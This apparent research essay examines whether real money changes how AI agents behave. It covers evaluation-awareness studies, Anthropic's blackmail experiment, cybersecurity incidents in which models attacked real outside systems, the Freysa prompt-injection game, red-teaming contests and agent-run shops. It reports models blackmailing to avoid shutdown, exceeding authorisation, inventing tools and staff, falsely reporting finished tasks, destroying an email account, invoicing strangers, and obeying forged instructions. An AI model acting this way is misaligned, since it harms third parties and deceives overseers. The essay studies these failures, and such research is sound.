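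The researchers kept their side of the deal. They donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had most often requested, and ran a test for social bias that Gemini 2.0 Flash had asked for. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also pointed out that rewarding impressive confessions gives a model a reason to exaggerate.

While developing the prompt, the researchers added a notice that this was a test and they would not pay the reward. The models appeared to behave much the same with and without it. This was an informal check with a small reward, so it can't rule out an effect, but it provides no evidence that a sincere offer influences a model more than a pretend one.

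### Real or pretend, believed or not

Suppose an agent controls a wallet with $100 in it. The money may be real or pretend, and the agent may treat it as either.

| | The agent treats the money as real | The agent treats the money as pretend |
|---|---|---|
| The money is real | An agent in ordinary use pays a genuine bill | An agent spends from a live account that it takes for a test copy |
| The money is pretend | A convincing simulation leads an agent to protect an imaginary balance | An agent recognises a test and acts accordingly |

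A researcher must compare the two columns, with the money held fixed, to measure the effect of the agent's belief, and the two rows, with the belief held fixed, to measure the effect of the money. If the text is also the same, the agent should behave identically in both rows. The people around the agent may still behave differently, and they can lose the money if it is real.

"Belief" here can mean what a model states about its situation, what its actions suggest, or what researchers can detect in its internal activity, and these do not always agree.

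### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a conversation and ask whether it was a test. The answers depend heavily on the question's wording, so one group of researchers averaged the results over 162 versions. Asking the question can also suggest to the model that the conversation was a test.

Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, tried to avoid artificial cues by varying only the writing style. They paired programming questions with passages in the style of either an AI researcher, with technical terms and citations, or an ordinary user. The models could signal their suspicions indirectly, for example by adding type hints (notes on what kind of data each part expects) to their code. The researchers also told some models outright that they were in deployment,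 meaning normal use by real customers.

Models told that they were in deployment still classified 15% to 55% of the cases as evaluations. The researcher's style raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. Versions of a model that reasoned before answering had rates up to 31 points higher than versions that answered at once, and they picked up on details such as an unusually tidy specification. An instruction to flag suspected tests encourages a model to look for them, so the rates in ordinary use could be lower. Still, an operator who writes "this money is real" in the prompt can't assume that the agent will act on it, especially if the rest of the prompt reads like a research protocol.

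Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This avoids raising the subject with the model, but it misses any model that recognises a test and doesn't mention it.

### When Claude called the scenario real

The best-known evidence that belief matters comes from a blackmail study Anthropic published in 2025. The researchers gave models control of the email at a fictional company. Each model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that the executive was having an affair. The researchers closed off the harmless alternatives, for instance by making the other managers unreachable. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and several models from other developers did so in about 80% or more.

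In a further experiment, Anthropic told Claude to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. According to a first-person account of the study in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Claude used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being evaluated. The scenario was fictional in both groups, so real stakes can't explain the gap.

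Believing the story was real might have changed how Claude acted, but Claude itself had sorted the runs by whether it called the story real. Whatever led it to call the story real, such as focusing on the details of the plot, might also have led it to act out the story. The scenario was also very contrived, and critics complained that they couldn't tell which real situation it stood for.

A better test changes the model's apparent belief and keeps everything else the same. Researchers did this in 2026 with eight open-weight models, using questions about safety, misaligned behaviour, moral dilemmas and politics. They inserted a sentence about being tested into each model's reasoning and had the model continue from there. They also removed such sentences where the models had written them unprompted. Inserting a sentence a third of the way through hardly changed the answers, and removing the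 models' own sentences had only small effects. Inserting one at the very beginning had a larger effect on political questions, making noncommittal answers about 11 percentage points more common.

One explanation is that a model often settles on its answer early and comments on the test afterwards. If so, the two studies may be compatible, since Anthropic had asked Claude to judge the scenario before it acted. But the later experiment is also limited, because the models rarely misbehaved on these questions, which left little room for improvement, and because deleting a remark about a test may not remove the suspicion behind it. Another study did find that awareness of being tested changed behaviour, though it covered only one model on one safety benchmark.

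### Scheming or trying to please

Even if belief does change behaviour, the reason is unclear. Many researchers interpret better behaviour under observation as scheming, in which a model hides its real aims to avoid being retrained. Baek and colleagues propose that some of these models are being sycophantic, producing what they think their audience wants. For example, an AI safety researcher who sets up a dramatic scenario may seem to want a dramatic result.

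Baek and colleagues argue that scheming can't be the whole explanation for misbehaviour, because models often suspect a test even when the prompt says they are in deployment. A schemer that suspected a test should behave well, yet models misbehave under such prompts. Baek and colleagues concede that a sophisticated schemer might distrust the signs of a test and misbehave anyway. A simpler objection is that models suspect a test 15% to 55% of the time, and the misbehaviour could come from the remaining cases.

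They also measured activity inside one model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it processed examples in which another model behaved differently depending on whether it was being monitored. Patterns of activity associated with ratings were 75% stronger in the monitored examples, and patterns associated with getting caught were 7% stronger. But the patterns for getting caught were the most active in both conditions. The researchers conclude that current methods can't separate the two motives. In another experiment, models they trained to be more sycophantic also became more sensitive to signs of evaluation.

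The blackmail figures count against the simplest version of this theory. If Claude had been performing for researchers, it should have blackmailed more often when it thought they were watching, but it did so much less often. A more cautious version may still hold, because a model could also try to please researchers by behaving well. Anthropic has since run simulations on more recent models from six developers, looking for cases in which a model protects another model or tries to influence an evaluation against the user's instructions.

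Given this dispute, an agent in a real-stakes experiment that thinks it is being tested might behave better than it otherwise would, or it might act more dramatically.

### Real systems that models called simulated

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which models acted on real systems after being told that they were in a simulation. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. A configuration error gave them access, and they broke into the systems of outside organisations that had no part in the exercises.

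Anthropic at first explained the incidents by saying that the models believed their targets were part of the exercise, because the models had written this in their reasoning. It later regretted basing such a strong claim on the models' own statements. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite clear evidence that they were real. When investigators showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding work, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls the model's original reasoning biased, because the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

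The investigators then restarted the model from points in the original record and edited what it could see. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it could do harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A second, unreleased Anthropic model stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

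Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, because it assumed that the company had been included in the exercise. It attacked much less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In this case, the model already believed that the target was real, and its decision to attack depended on whether it thought it had permission.

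Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. That model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted this way only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true, so their behaviour in the copy is a poor guide to what they would do to a system they recognised as real.

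### The money or the belief

There is no evidence that whether money is real affects a model by itself, and it could not if the weights are fixed and the text is identical. Descriptions of money do affect models, but inconsistently. They made no difference to accuracy on simple tasks, made several recent models more cautious with large sums, and changed cooperation in ways that look more like sensitivity to notation than concern about losses.

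The case that belief matters is stronger but still far from settled. The gap between 55% and 6.5% is large, and the reruns of the cybersecurity incidents show that changing the evidence a model is given can sometimes change what it does. But Claude Mythos 5 took a great deal of persuading, and inserting remarks about a test into other models' reasoning did very little. The effect of belief probably depends on the model and on how early in its reasoning it considers whether the situation is real.

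An operator who wants an agent to take its situation seriously should therefore focus on what the agent reads, which a good simulation can supply without risking money. Real money may help by producing convincing detail, such as genuine receipts and customers who complain. But it doesn't guarantee that the agent will believe its situation is real. Claude Mythos 5 was connected to the real internet and still described it as a simulation. The stronger reason to use real money is its effect on the people who deal with the agent.

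## What happens when people pay to attack an agent that holds money?

Freysa, an AI agent that held a prize fund, went live on 22 November 2024 on Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum. People paid to send it messages, and whoever persuaded it to release the money would win the whole fund. A player succeeded after about a week. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players sent 482 messages before one of them won $47,316.05.

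Card points out in a blog post that the Freysa game reversed the AI-box experiments by having humans try to persuade an AI. The players also paid for every attempt, so the game is a good case for studying how spending their own money affects attackers.

### One rule and nothing behind it

Freysa's standing instructions contained a single rule. According to Starlog's *Freysa*, a summary of the project's documentation, they told the model to give people money "under no circumstances" and warned that it would fail if it did. They also asked the model to "assume" that a financial team would act on its decision, which may have made the money sound hypothetical.

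The developers published this prompt and the source code, so attackers could practice on their own model before paying. This practice was only approximate because the documentation did not identify the exact model, as SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa* notes. Card believed it was GPT-4, while ForkLog's *AI Bot Challenge* described it as an open-source model.

Freysa had one tool for approving a transfer and another for rejecting it. If it approved, a smart contract paid out. No person or program checked the decision first, so it lacked the middle layer of fixed rules that Davidovic and Tourpe recommend for payments.

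Players posed as security auditors and made philosophical and emotional appeals in messages of at most 1,000 characters. The winning message announced a new session, redefined the approval tool as a way of accepting money, and offered a donation. In *0xfreysa/agent*, the programmer Simon Willison, who found the log in the site's code, calls the game a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive. Prompt injection is writing text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The winner's tricks were not new, since Card had seen similar ones work on other models.

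The OECD's incident monitor lists the result as harm to property in *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024). That classification is odd because Freysa was a game in which every player was trying to win the same money.

### What the fees add up to

The first message cost $10, and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, up to a cap of $4,500. Below the cap, message n cost 10 × 1.0078ⁿ⁻¹ dollars. By this formula, message 482 cost about $420, and all 482 messages together cost 10 × (1.0078⁴⁸² − 1) / 0.0078, or about $53,000, an average of about $110 each.

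Reports of the final fee differ. The Block's later article, *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, gives $449.22, and Willison gives $444.36. The Decoder reported that fees reached $4,500, but that was the cap, which the formula does not reach until about message 787. The Decoder also gave an average cost of $418.93 per message, which is close to the price of the last message and nearly four times the true average.

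The two credible figures are still 6% to 7% above the formula, probably because players paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, which rose against the dollar during the game. ForkLog's report from shortly before the end fits this explanation. After 461 messages, the next one cost $379, whereas the formula gives about $359.

The developers started the prize pool with $3,000 and added 70% of each fee, about $37,000 in total, which makes about $40,000. A 6% to 7% rise in the price of ether would bring that to between $42,000 and $43,000, leaving about $4,500 of the prize unexplained.

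### When a message was worth the money

A player who cares only about money breaks even when the chance of winning equals the fee divided by the pool. The table uses the formula's prices and does not adjust for ether's rise in value.

| Message | Fee | Pool | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $3,000 | 0.33% |
| 100 | $22 | $4,100 | 0.53% |
| 200 | $47 | $6,300 | 0.74% |
| 300 | $102 | $11,300 | 0.90% |
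| 400 | $222 | $22,200 | 1.00% |
| 482 | $420 | $40,100 | 1.05% |

With the fee and prize that Willison and The Block reported, the last player needed about a 0.94% chance of winning to break even. *Freysa AI Explained*, a guide from the payment company Plisio, says that players got about 15% of each fee back in the project's own tokens, so the real figure may have been nearer 0.8%.

The fee rose 42-fold during the game, but the chance of winning a player needed to break even only tripled, because most of each fee went into the prize pool. If the game had continued, that chance would have levelled off at about 1.1% until the fee reached its cap. So by the end, the fee mainly kept out people who couldn't afford to lose $400 and did much less to discourage people with weak ideas.

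The rising price did not stop newcomers either. ForkLog counted 183 players after 461 messages, and the final count was 195. Unless some were earlier players using new wallets, at least twelve of the last 21 messages came from new players, who each paid $379 or more. The prize of over $40,000 and its publicity evidently attracted people about as fast as the price put others off. The last 86 messages brought in half of all the fees.

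The rules also affected when people attacked. A player with a promising message could use it on the first day, when the pool held $3,000, or wait for a larger prize and risk someone else winning first. Some of the best attacks may have come late for this reason, so the 481 failures are weak evidence of how hard the agent was to beat. One success is also too few to estimate a success rate.

Some players may not have been trying very hard to persuade the agent. If nobody had won after 1,500 messages, a timer would have started, and an hour without a message would have ended the game. (ForkLog gives the number as 150, probably by mistake.) The last sender would have received 10% of the pool, and all the players would have shared the rest in proportion to how many messages they had sent, regardless of price. By the formula, players would have paid in nearly $3.8 million by then, and each message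 would have returned about $1,600. A $10 message on the first day was therefore also a cheap bet that nobody would win. The project's tradable token gave people another reason to take part.

Card compares the game to a slot machine. The players knew similar tricks and could win only each other's money, so who found a working message first depended partly on luck. If the developers also set the model to vary its answers at random, even a poor message had some chance of working.

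### Cheaper messages, same result

The developers cut the maximum fee to $20 for the second round because, they said, the cost of the first had scared many people away. According to The Block, a player won that round in a similar way and collected $12,920. At most $14 of each fee went into the pool, so if the pool again started at about $3,000, players must have sent roughly 700 messages or more. The player who sent the last message needed only about a 0.15% chance of winning to break even.

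In the third round, players had five messages in which to make the agent say "I love you". The maximum fee was $200, and the winner received $20,843. The developers also ran a contest to write a meme guide, with a prize of $15,632. Alea Research reports that the winner typed a command that set off a leftover test feature instead of writing a good meme. A fourth round, in February 2025, had a pool of more than $200,000 but was not an attack on the money. Bankless' *Freysa Act IV* describes a contest in which people paid about 0.1 ether each to enter their own agents, more than 1,200 in total, which competed for influence over one another.

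Players beat Freysa in each of the first three rounds, whether the maximum fee was $4,500, $20 or $200, so high fees weren't necessary for a successful attack. But the developers also changed the agent or its task each time, so the rounds don't show how much the fee mattered.

### Contests that cost nothing to enter

Security researchers usually pay people to attack agents instead of charging them. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the largest such contests, with sponsorship from AI developers and the British government's AI Security Institute. The prizes are real, but the agents use simulated tools, so attacks move no real money.

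*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which ran for a month in spring 2025. Attackers tried to make agents break their rules, either by talking to them directly or by indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest devoted to indirect attacks. To succeed, an attacker usually also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing what had happened.

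A smaller contest in 2026 came closer to Freysa's subject. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a simulated bank whose payment agent had tighter restrictions at each successive level. There were five levels, and most of the prize money was for beating the last one.

| Contest | Cost per attempt | Prize money | Participants | Attempts | Attempts per participant | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
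| Freysa, first round | $10 to about $449 | $47,316 | 195 | 482 | 2.5 | 1, which ended the game |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Free | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | About 900 | Over 62,000 (3.4%) |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Free | $40,000 | 464 | 271,588 | 585 | 8,648 (3.2%) |
| APort Vault | Free | $6,500 | 1,128 sessions | 4,371 | 3.9 per session | $5,000 top prize unclaimed |

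*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, apparently because that figure counts user sessions instead of individual attempts. Even the 3.4% isn't comparable with Freysa's one win, because Freysa paid only for the first success. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge rewarded people partly for their total number of successes, which encouraged them to repeat whatever worked.

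Other prize rules encourage different kinds of attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest in which the top scorer won $8,000, but the organisers also paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and a rival could take that prize by finding a shorter one. This presumably produced some very compact attacks, though a real thief has no reason to care about length.

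The $5,000 prize at APort Vault went unclaimed, but persuading the model could not have been enough to win it. At the last level the agent had no permission to pay anyone, and software outside the model blocked any payment it attempted. Freysa had no such check, so persuading the model was enough. Uchibeke, whose company develops this kind of check, later replayed the APort Vault attacks on 14 models. At the three levels where the agent could pay only approved recipients, money went to someone else in 140 of 76,842 replays without the check and in none of 69,297 replays with it.

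Gray Swan has repeated its indirect-injection contest, with rounds up to August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a newer three-week bounty with large prizes for attacks on agents in the production harnesses that customers use. Using these harnesses makes the target more realistic, but attackers still don't have to pay.

### Two weeks in a shared chat room

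In February 2026, twenty AI researchers volunteered to spend two weeks trying to break six agents, with no jackpot on offer (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 through OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each had its own virtual computer, a memory that lasted between conversations, an email account, and access to Discord, a chat service where its owner and other people could write to it.

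The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. Some agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't.

In one case, a researcher asked Ash, a colleague's agent, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash let slip that a secret existed, and the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but the researcher kept pressing, and it eventually suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. After asking for and receiving confirmation, Ash carried out the reset, damaging its owner's property and losing access to its own mail.

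This attack took several days and depended on Ash remembering earlier conversations. Nobody could have done this in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, where the attacker planted one piece of text and the agent responded once. Freysa's players could write again, but only for a higher fee.

The researchers made the agents easier to attack by giving them unrestricted access to their computers and letting strangers talk to them directly, which OpenClaw's security guidance warns against. Shapira and colleagues also say that they were looking for examples of failure and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. Ten breaches by twenty people therefore does not give a success rate comparable to Gray Swan's, but it does show that skilled people can find serious problems without a large prize.

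### Payment, prize, numbers or persistence

Payment is the weakest explanation for what attackers achieved. Its most visible effect was to limit practice. Freysa's players sent an average of 2.5 messages each, while participants in Gray Swan's free contests made hundreds of attempts. Some of Freysa's players may have rehearsed privately, and people who had paid $400 probably chose their words carefully. But the winning message used familiar tricks, and a similar approach worked when messages cost no more than $20.

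Larger prizes seem to attract more people. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge offered about four times as much money as the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and drew about four times as many participants, so both offered roughly $86 per person. Their success rates were also almost the same, though this could easily be a coincidence because the contests used different models and tasks and defined success differently. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think the larger prize fund made individual attacks better.

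Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between how many people attacked a model and how often the attacks succeeded. This is weak evidence, because most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and such a narrow range could hide a real effect. A large crowd may matter mainly because it is more likely to include a few exceptional people. Four of the five attack templates that worked most widely in that contest each came from a single person. In Uchibeke's replays without the check, two of 790 sessions produced half of the forbidden payments at the middle levels.

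There is better evidence that persistence works. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the number of successful attacks on each model, even the strongest, rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout. Attackers may still have learned as they went, since they could move on to harder targets as they improved, keeping the success rate steady. For several models the count also rose faster for a while, perhaps because someone had found a good method and reused it.

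Persistence can also mean keeping up pressure within one conversation, as the researcher did with Ash. Uchibeke tested this by replaying each attack both as a full conversation and as its last message alone. The full conversation greatly helped one kind of attack, which relied on forged receipts, but made little difference to most of the others.

A good collection of old attacks can replace much of this effort. Gray Swan's researchers reran attacks that had worked in the 2025 challenge on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. A single attempt broke 20% to 60% of the rules they tested, depending on the model, and ten attempts broke nearly all of them on most models.

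The choice of model also made a large difference. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, where models faced the same crowd for the same prizes, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold gap. Nothing in the evidence on fees or prize money suggests an effect nearly as large.

An operator who wants a hard test should therefore let a few skilled people try many times, and should probably not charge them. Freysa's players paid about $53,000 in fees for 482 attempts, whereas Dziemian and colleagues got more than 270,000 attempts for $40,000 in prizes. The main advantage of a fee is that the players fund the prize.

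Charging for each attempt may also make the test less realistic, because a thief can often write to a deployed agent for little or nothing. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes two large losses outside any contest. In one, an attacker got xAI's Grok to pass a hidden instruction to Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a crypto wallet. Bankrbot then sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000. In the other, a stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320 in cryptocurrency, and the agent sent all of its tokens, reportedly by mistake. Its operator valued them at about $450,000.

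## What do agents do when they run a business with real money?

Freysa only had to decide whether to release the money. An agent that runs a business makes dozens of decisions a day, and most of the people it deals with want something ordinary, such as a cold drink. In 2025 and 2026, companies let agents run real shops, a café and some very small start-ups, most of which lost money. Agents with plenty of customers tended to give things away, while those with none sent unwanted email to strangers.

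### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Project Vend started in spring 2025 as a shop with a small fridge, a few baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Staff from Andon Labs filled the shelves for an hourly fee.

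The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind, though six cans sell online for $15. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

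Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes. It let others use the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted, and it gave some items away. An employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when almost all of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed that this was a good point and announced that it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days. After a joke request for a tungsten cube made metal cubes popular, it quoted prices for them without checking its costs. Buying cubes to resell for less than it had paid caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

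The same customers tried to get instructions for making harmful substances, and Claudius refused. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests that seemed harmless, such as those for a lower price.

On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after deciding that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke, and it cited an imaginary meeting with Anthropic's security team as support. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, but notes that Claudius had found some real deception in its set-up, since its instructions described email but it was using Slack.

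By August 2025, seven machines were in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of just over $14,000 to more than 500 people. No agent had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in to help.

One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" in which it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, after the customer had "corrected" its arithmetic. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against $40 of revenue. It then asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders. At another machine, someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but a person had to approve every purchase and no order went out. Real money was at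 stake in these shops, but less than the agents' promises imply, because people helped prevent the largest losses.

Agents also made things up. A GPT-5 agent falsely claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, gave the tool's name and inputs, and stuck to the claim when one of Andon Labs' founders threatened to shut the agent down. Another agent, running on the small model gpt-oss-20b, invented a four-person pricing team and named all four members, after noting in its reasoning that it should not fabricate real names. Andon Labs found that practically all the apparent deception consisted of agents inventing something to satisfy whoever was asking.

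### Better tools and stricter procedures

Anthropic published the results of a second phase in December 2025. It had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewritten the instructions and opened machines in New York and London. New software kept a record of customers and showed Claudius what it had paid for each item. Claudius could also use a browser to check prices and delivery times, and create payment links so that customers paid before it ordered anything for them. It still had to buy stock through a person.

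Weeks in which the business lost money became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a procedure that made Claudius research the price and delivery time before answering a request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. A separate agent for custom clothing and gifts also did well, and even made money on some tungsten cubes after Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them.

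Anthropic had also given Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, to set sales targets and approve financial decisions. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Seymour granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each gave up the whole price, while a discount gave up only part of it. Some nights the two agents talked until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its blind spots.

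Anthropic introduced the changes over several months with no unchanged shop for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped. Customer behavior changed too, as employees grew tired of pressing for deals and those still interested moved on to other tricks.

One engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were enthusiastic until another employee told them that an American law from 1958 bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire someone who had reported shoplifting as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another time, an employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the new boss. Claudius then announced that a staff member called Mihir was now chief executive, and Anthropic had to intervene.

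### Seventy journalists

In November 2025, Anthropic let *The Wall Street Journal* try the shop in its newsroom for three weeks. *To Vima*, a Greek newspaper, carries the account by Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine. The trial began with the older version of Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claudius kept firmly to its rules when only a handful of people were in the chat, before Stern let in nearly 70 colleagues.

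When an AI agent sold goods at a newspaper, one journalist spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and the agent announced a day of free goods. Another journalist cited a made-up company rule and told the agent to stop charging, and it cut all its prices to zero. The agent also bought a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

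After a week, Anthropic switched to the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. The new version turned down requests for lower prices for a while. Then the reporter behind the Soviet story produced a forged company charter and forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the documents and accepted them, and everything was free again.

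This result is hard to reconcile with the improvement at Anthropic, where a similar set-up had mostly stopped losing money. The obvious difference is that Anthropic's employees had been trying to fool Claudius for months and were getting bored, while the journalists were new to it and had a story to write. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model lost track of its instructions because the conversation had grown so long. The two explanations could both be true, because 70 eager customers also write a lot of messages.

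An agent called Vendo did better against about 25 journalists at *Fortune* in 2026. They asked it for firearms and marijuana, and one used Claude to forge a letter from a hotel. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo rejected the letter. The better result may reflect progress since the newsroom trial, though a model has reasons to refuse to supply a gun that don't apply to giving away a bag of crisps. Vendo had more trouble with ordinary work. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

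### A boutique and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop to the public in San Francisco, run by Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna designed the logo, chose the stock and hired two people. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) adds that Luna did not tell them at their interviews that their only boss would be an AI, and failed to schedule anyone for opening day.

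Luna did not make every decision. People at Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, describes how Luna asked "the Board" whenever a tool broke or the right strategy was unclear.

etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months just over $60,000 remained and revenue was about $20,000. The Claude model alone had cost about $20,000. These figures probably understate the loss. If the revenue went back into the account, the shop had spent about $60,000 from it, including $37,500 if it paid the rent for all five months. The rest could hardly have covered the stock, the furnishings and several people's wages, and Andon Labs pays the staff itself. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports a loss of $62,000 after four months. Either that figure includes costs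 that other reports leave out, or it is the remaining balance misreported as a loss.

Luna was as generous to its staff as Claudius had been to its customers. It approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop, and excused 27 late arrivals. When a worker asked for a small advance on her pay, it offered to send the money through Venmo, a payment app on which it had no account. It also posted an employee's salary in a public channel. etailment reports that Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law.

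In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a lateness policy but forgotten it, and acted only after a reminder, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

The shop's problem was that few people came, and those who did found a $25 book priced at $48. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found the place empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. Press accounts do not describe customers talking Luna into giveaways. One of the clerks felt he was almost running the store himself while an AI kept a checklist. If he is right, we could learn little about the agent from the shop's losses or any future profits.

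Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, run by a Google Gemini agent named Mona. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within a month the café had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. Mona arranged the electricity and got a permit for outdoor seating, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited memory, since an agent that can no longer see an old order may place it again. Some of the spending was on setup, so the first month is a poor guide to whether the café could ever cover its costs.

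Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg in June that humans could probably not do much better than the agent in charge of Anthropic's vending machine. But when Andon Labs released Pion, the software behind its businesses, in September, the Russian article *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026) reported that the projects running on it, including the vending machines, were still losing money. Petersson may have been referring to the quality of the agent's decisions rather than its profits, or only to that one machine. Andon Labs also has mixed interests, because its main customers are AI developers, as AI Engineer's *Andon Labs* notes, and it now offers other people the means to run a company the same way.

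### Start-ups without customers

Bottleneck Labs, another company, ran two experiments in 2026 in which agents had to find customers themselves. The company is the only source for most of what happened, and its posts promote its own work, but it published the full records of the later experiment, so outsiders can check them.

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour run with one agent, Saul. Saul received a computer, an email address, $350 and a working iPhone app called GutCheck, with the prompt "Grow this business as much as possible, now." At the end, Saul had $250.50 and no new revenue, and the app had grown from 61 users to 66. The headline gives the loss as $447, which presumably includes the cost of running the model.

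Saul improved the app's code and then spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise. Bot checks blocked it from posting on several sites, and it could not log in to the advertising services. So it spent $99.50 on a campaign to recruit 50 testers and offered them an incentive to pay for the app, which in effect meant the company was buying its own product. It also sent many emails to people who had tried early versions, and changed the price six times in the last 12 hours, ending at zero.

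Some of its outreach was unobjectionable. Saul asked the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome whether it could mention the app on the group's forum, and he said yes. When the site blocked it, he agreed to post the message himself.

For the longer experiment, seven agents on different models each received a computer, an email address, a Stripe account for taking payments and a bank account with $300. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now," and they had 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports the combined results:

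| | All seven agents |
|---|---|
| Money at the start | $2,100.00 |
| Money at the end | $1,740.20 |
| Cost of running the models | About $2,800 |
| Emails sent | 2,797 |
| Genuine visitors to their websites | 11 |
| Invoices sent to strangers | $12,431 |
| Revenue from customers | $0 |

One agent did receive $5, but it had paid the money to itself.

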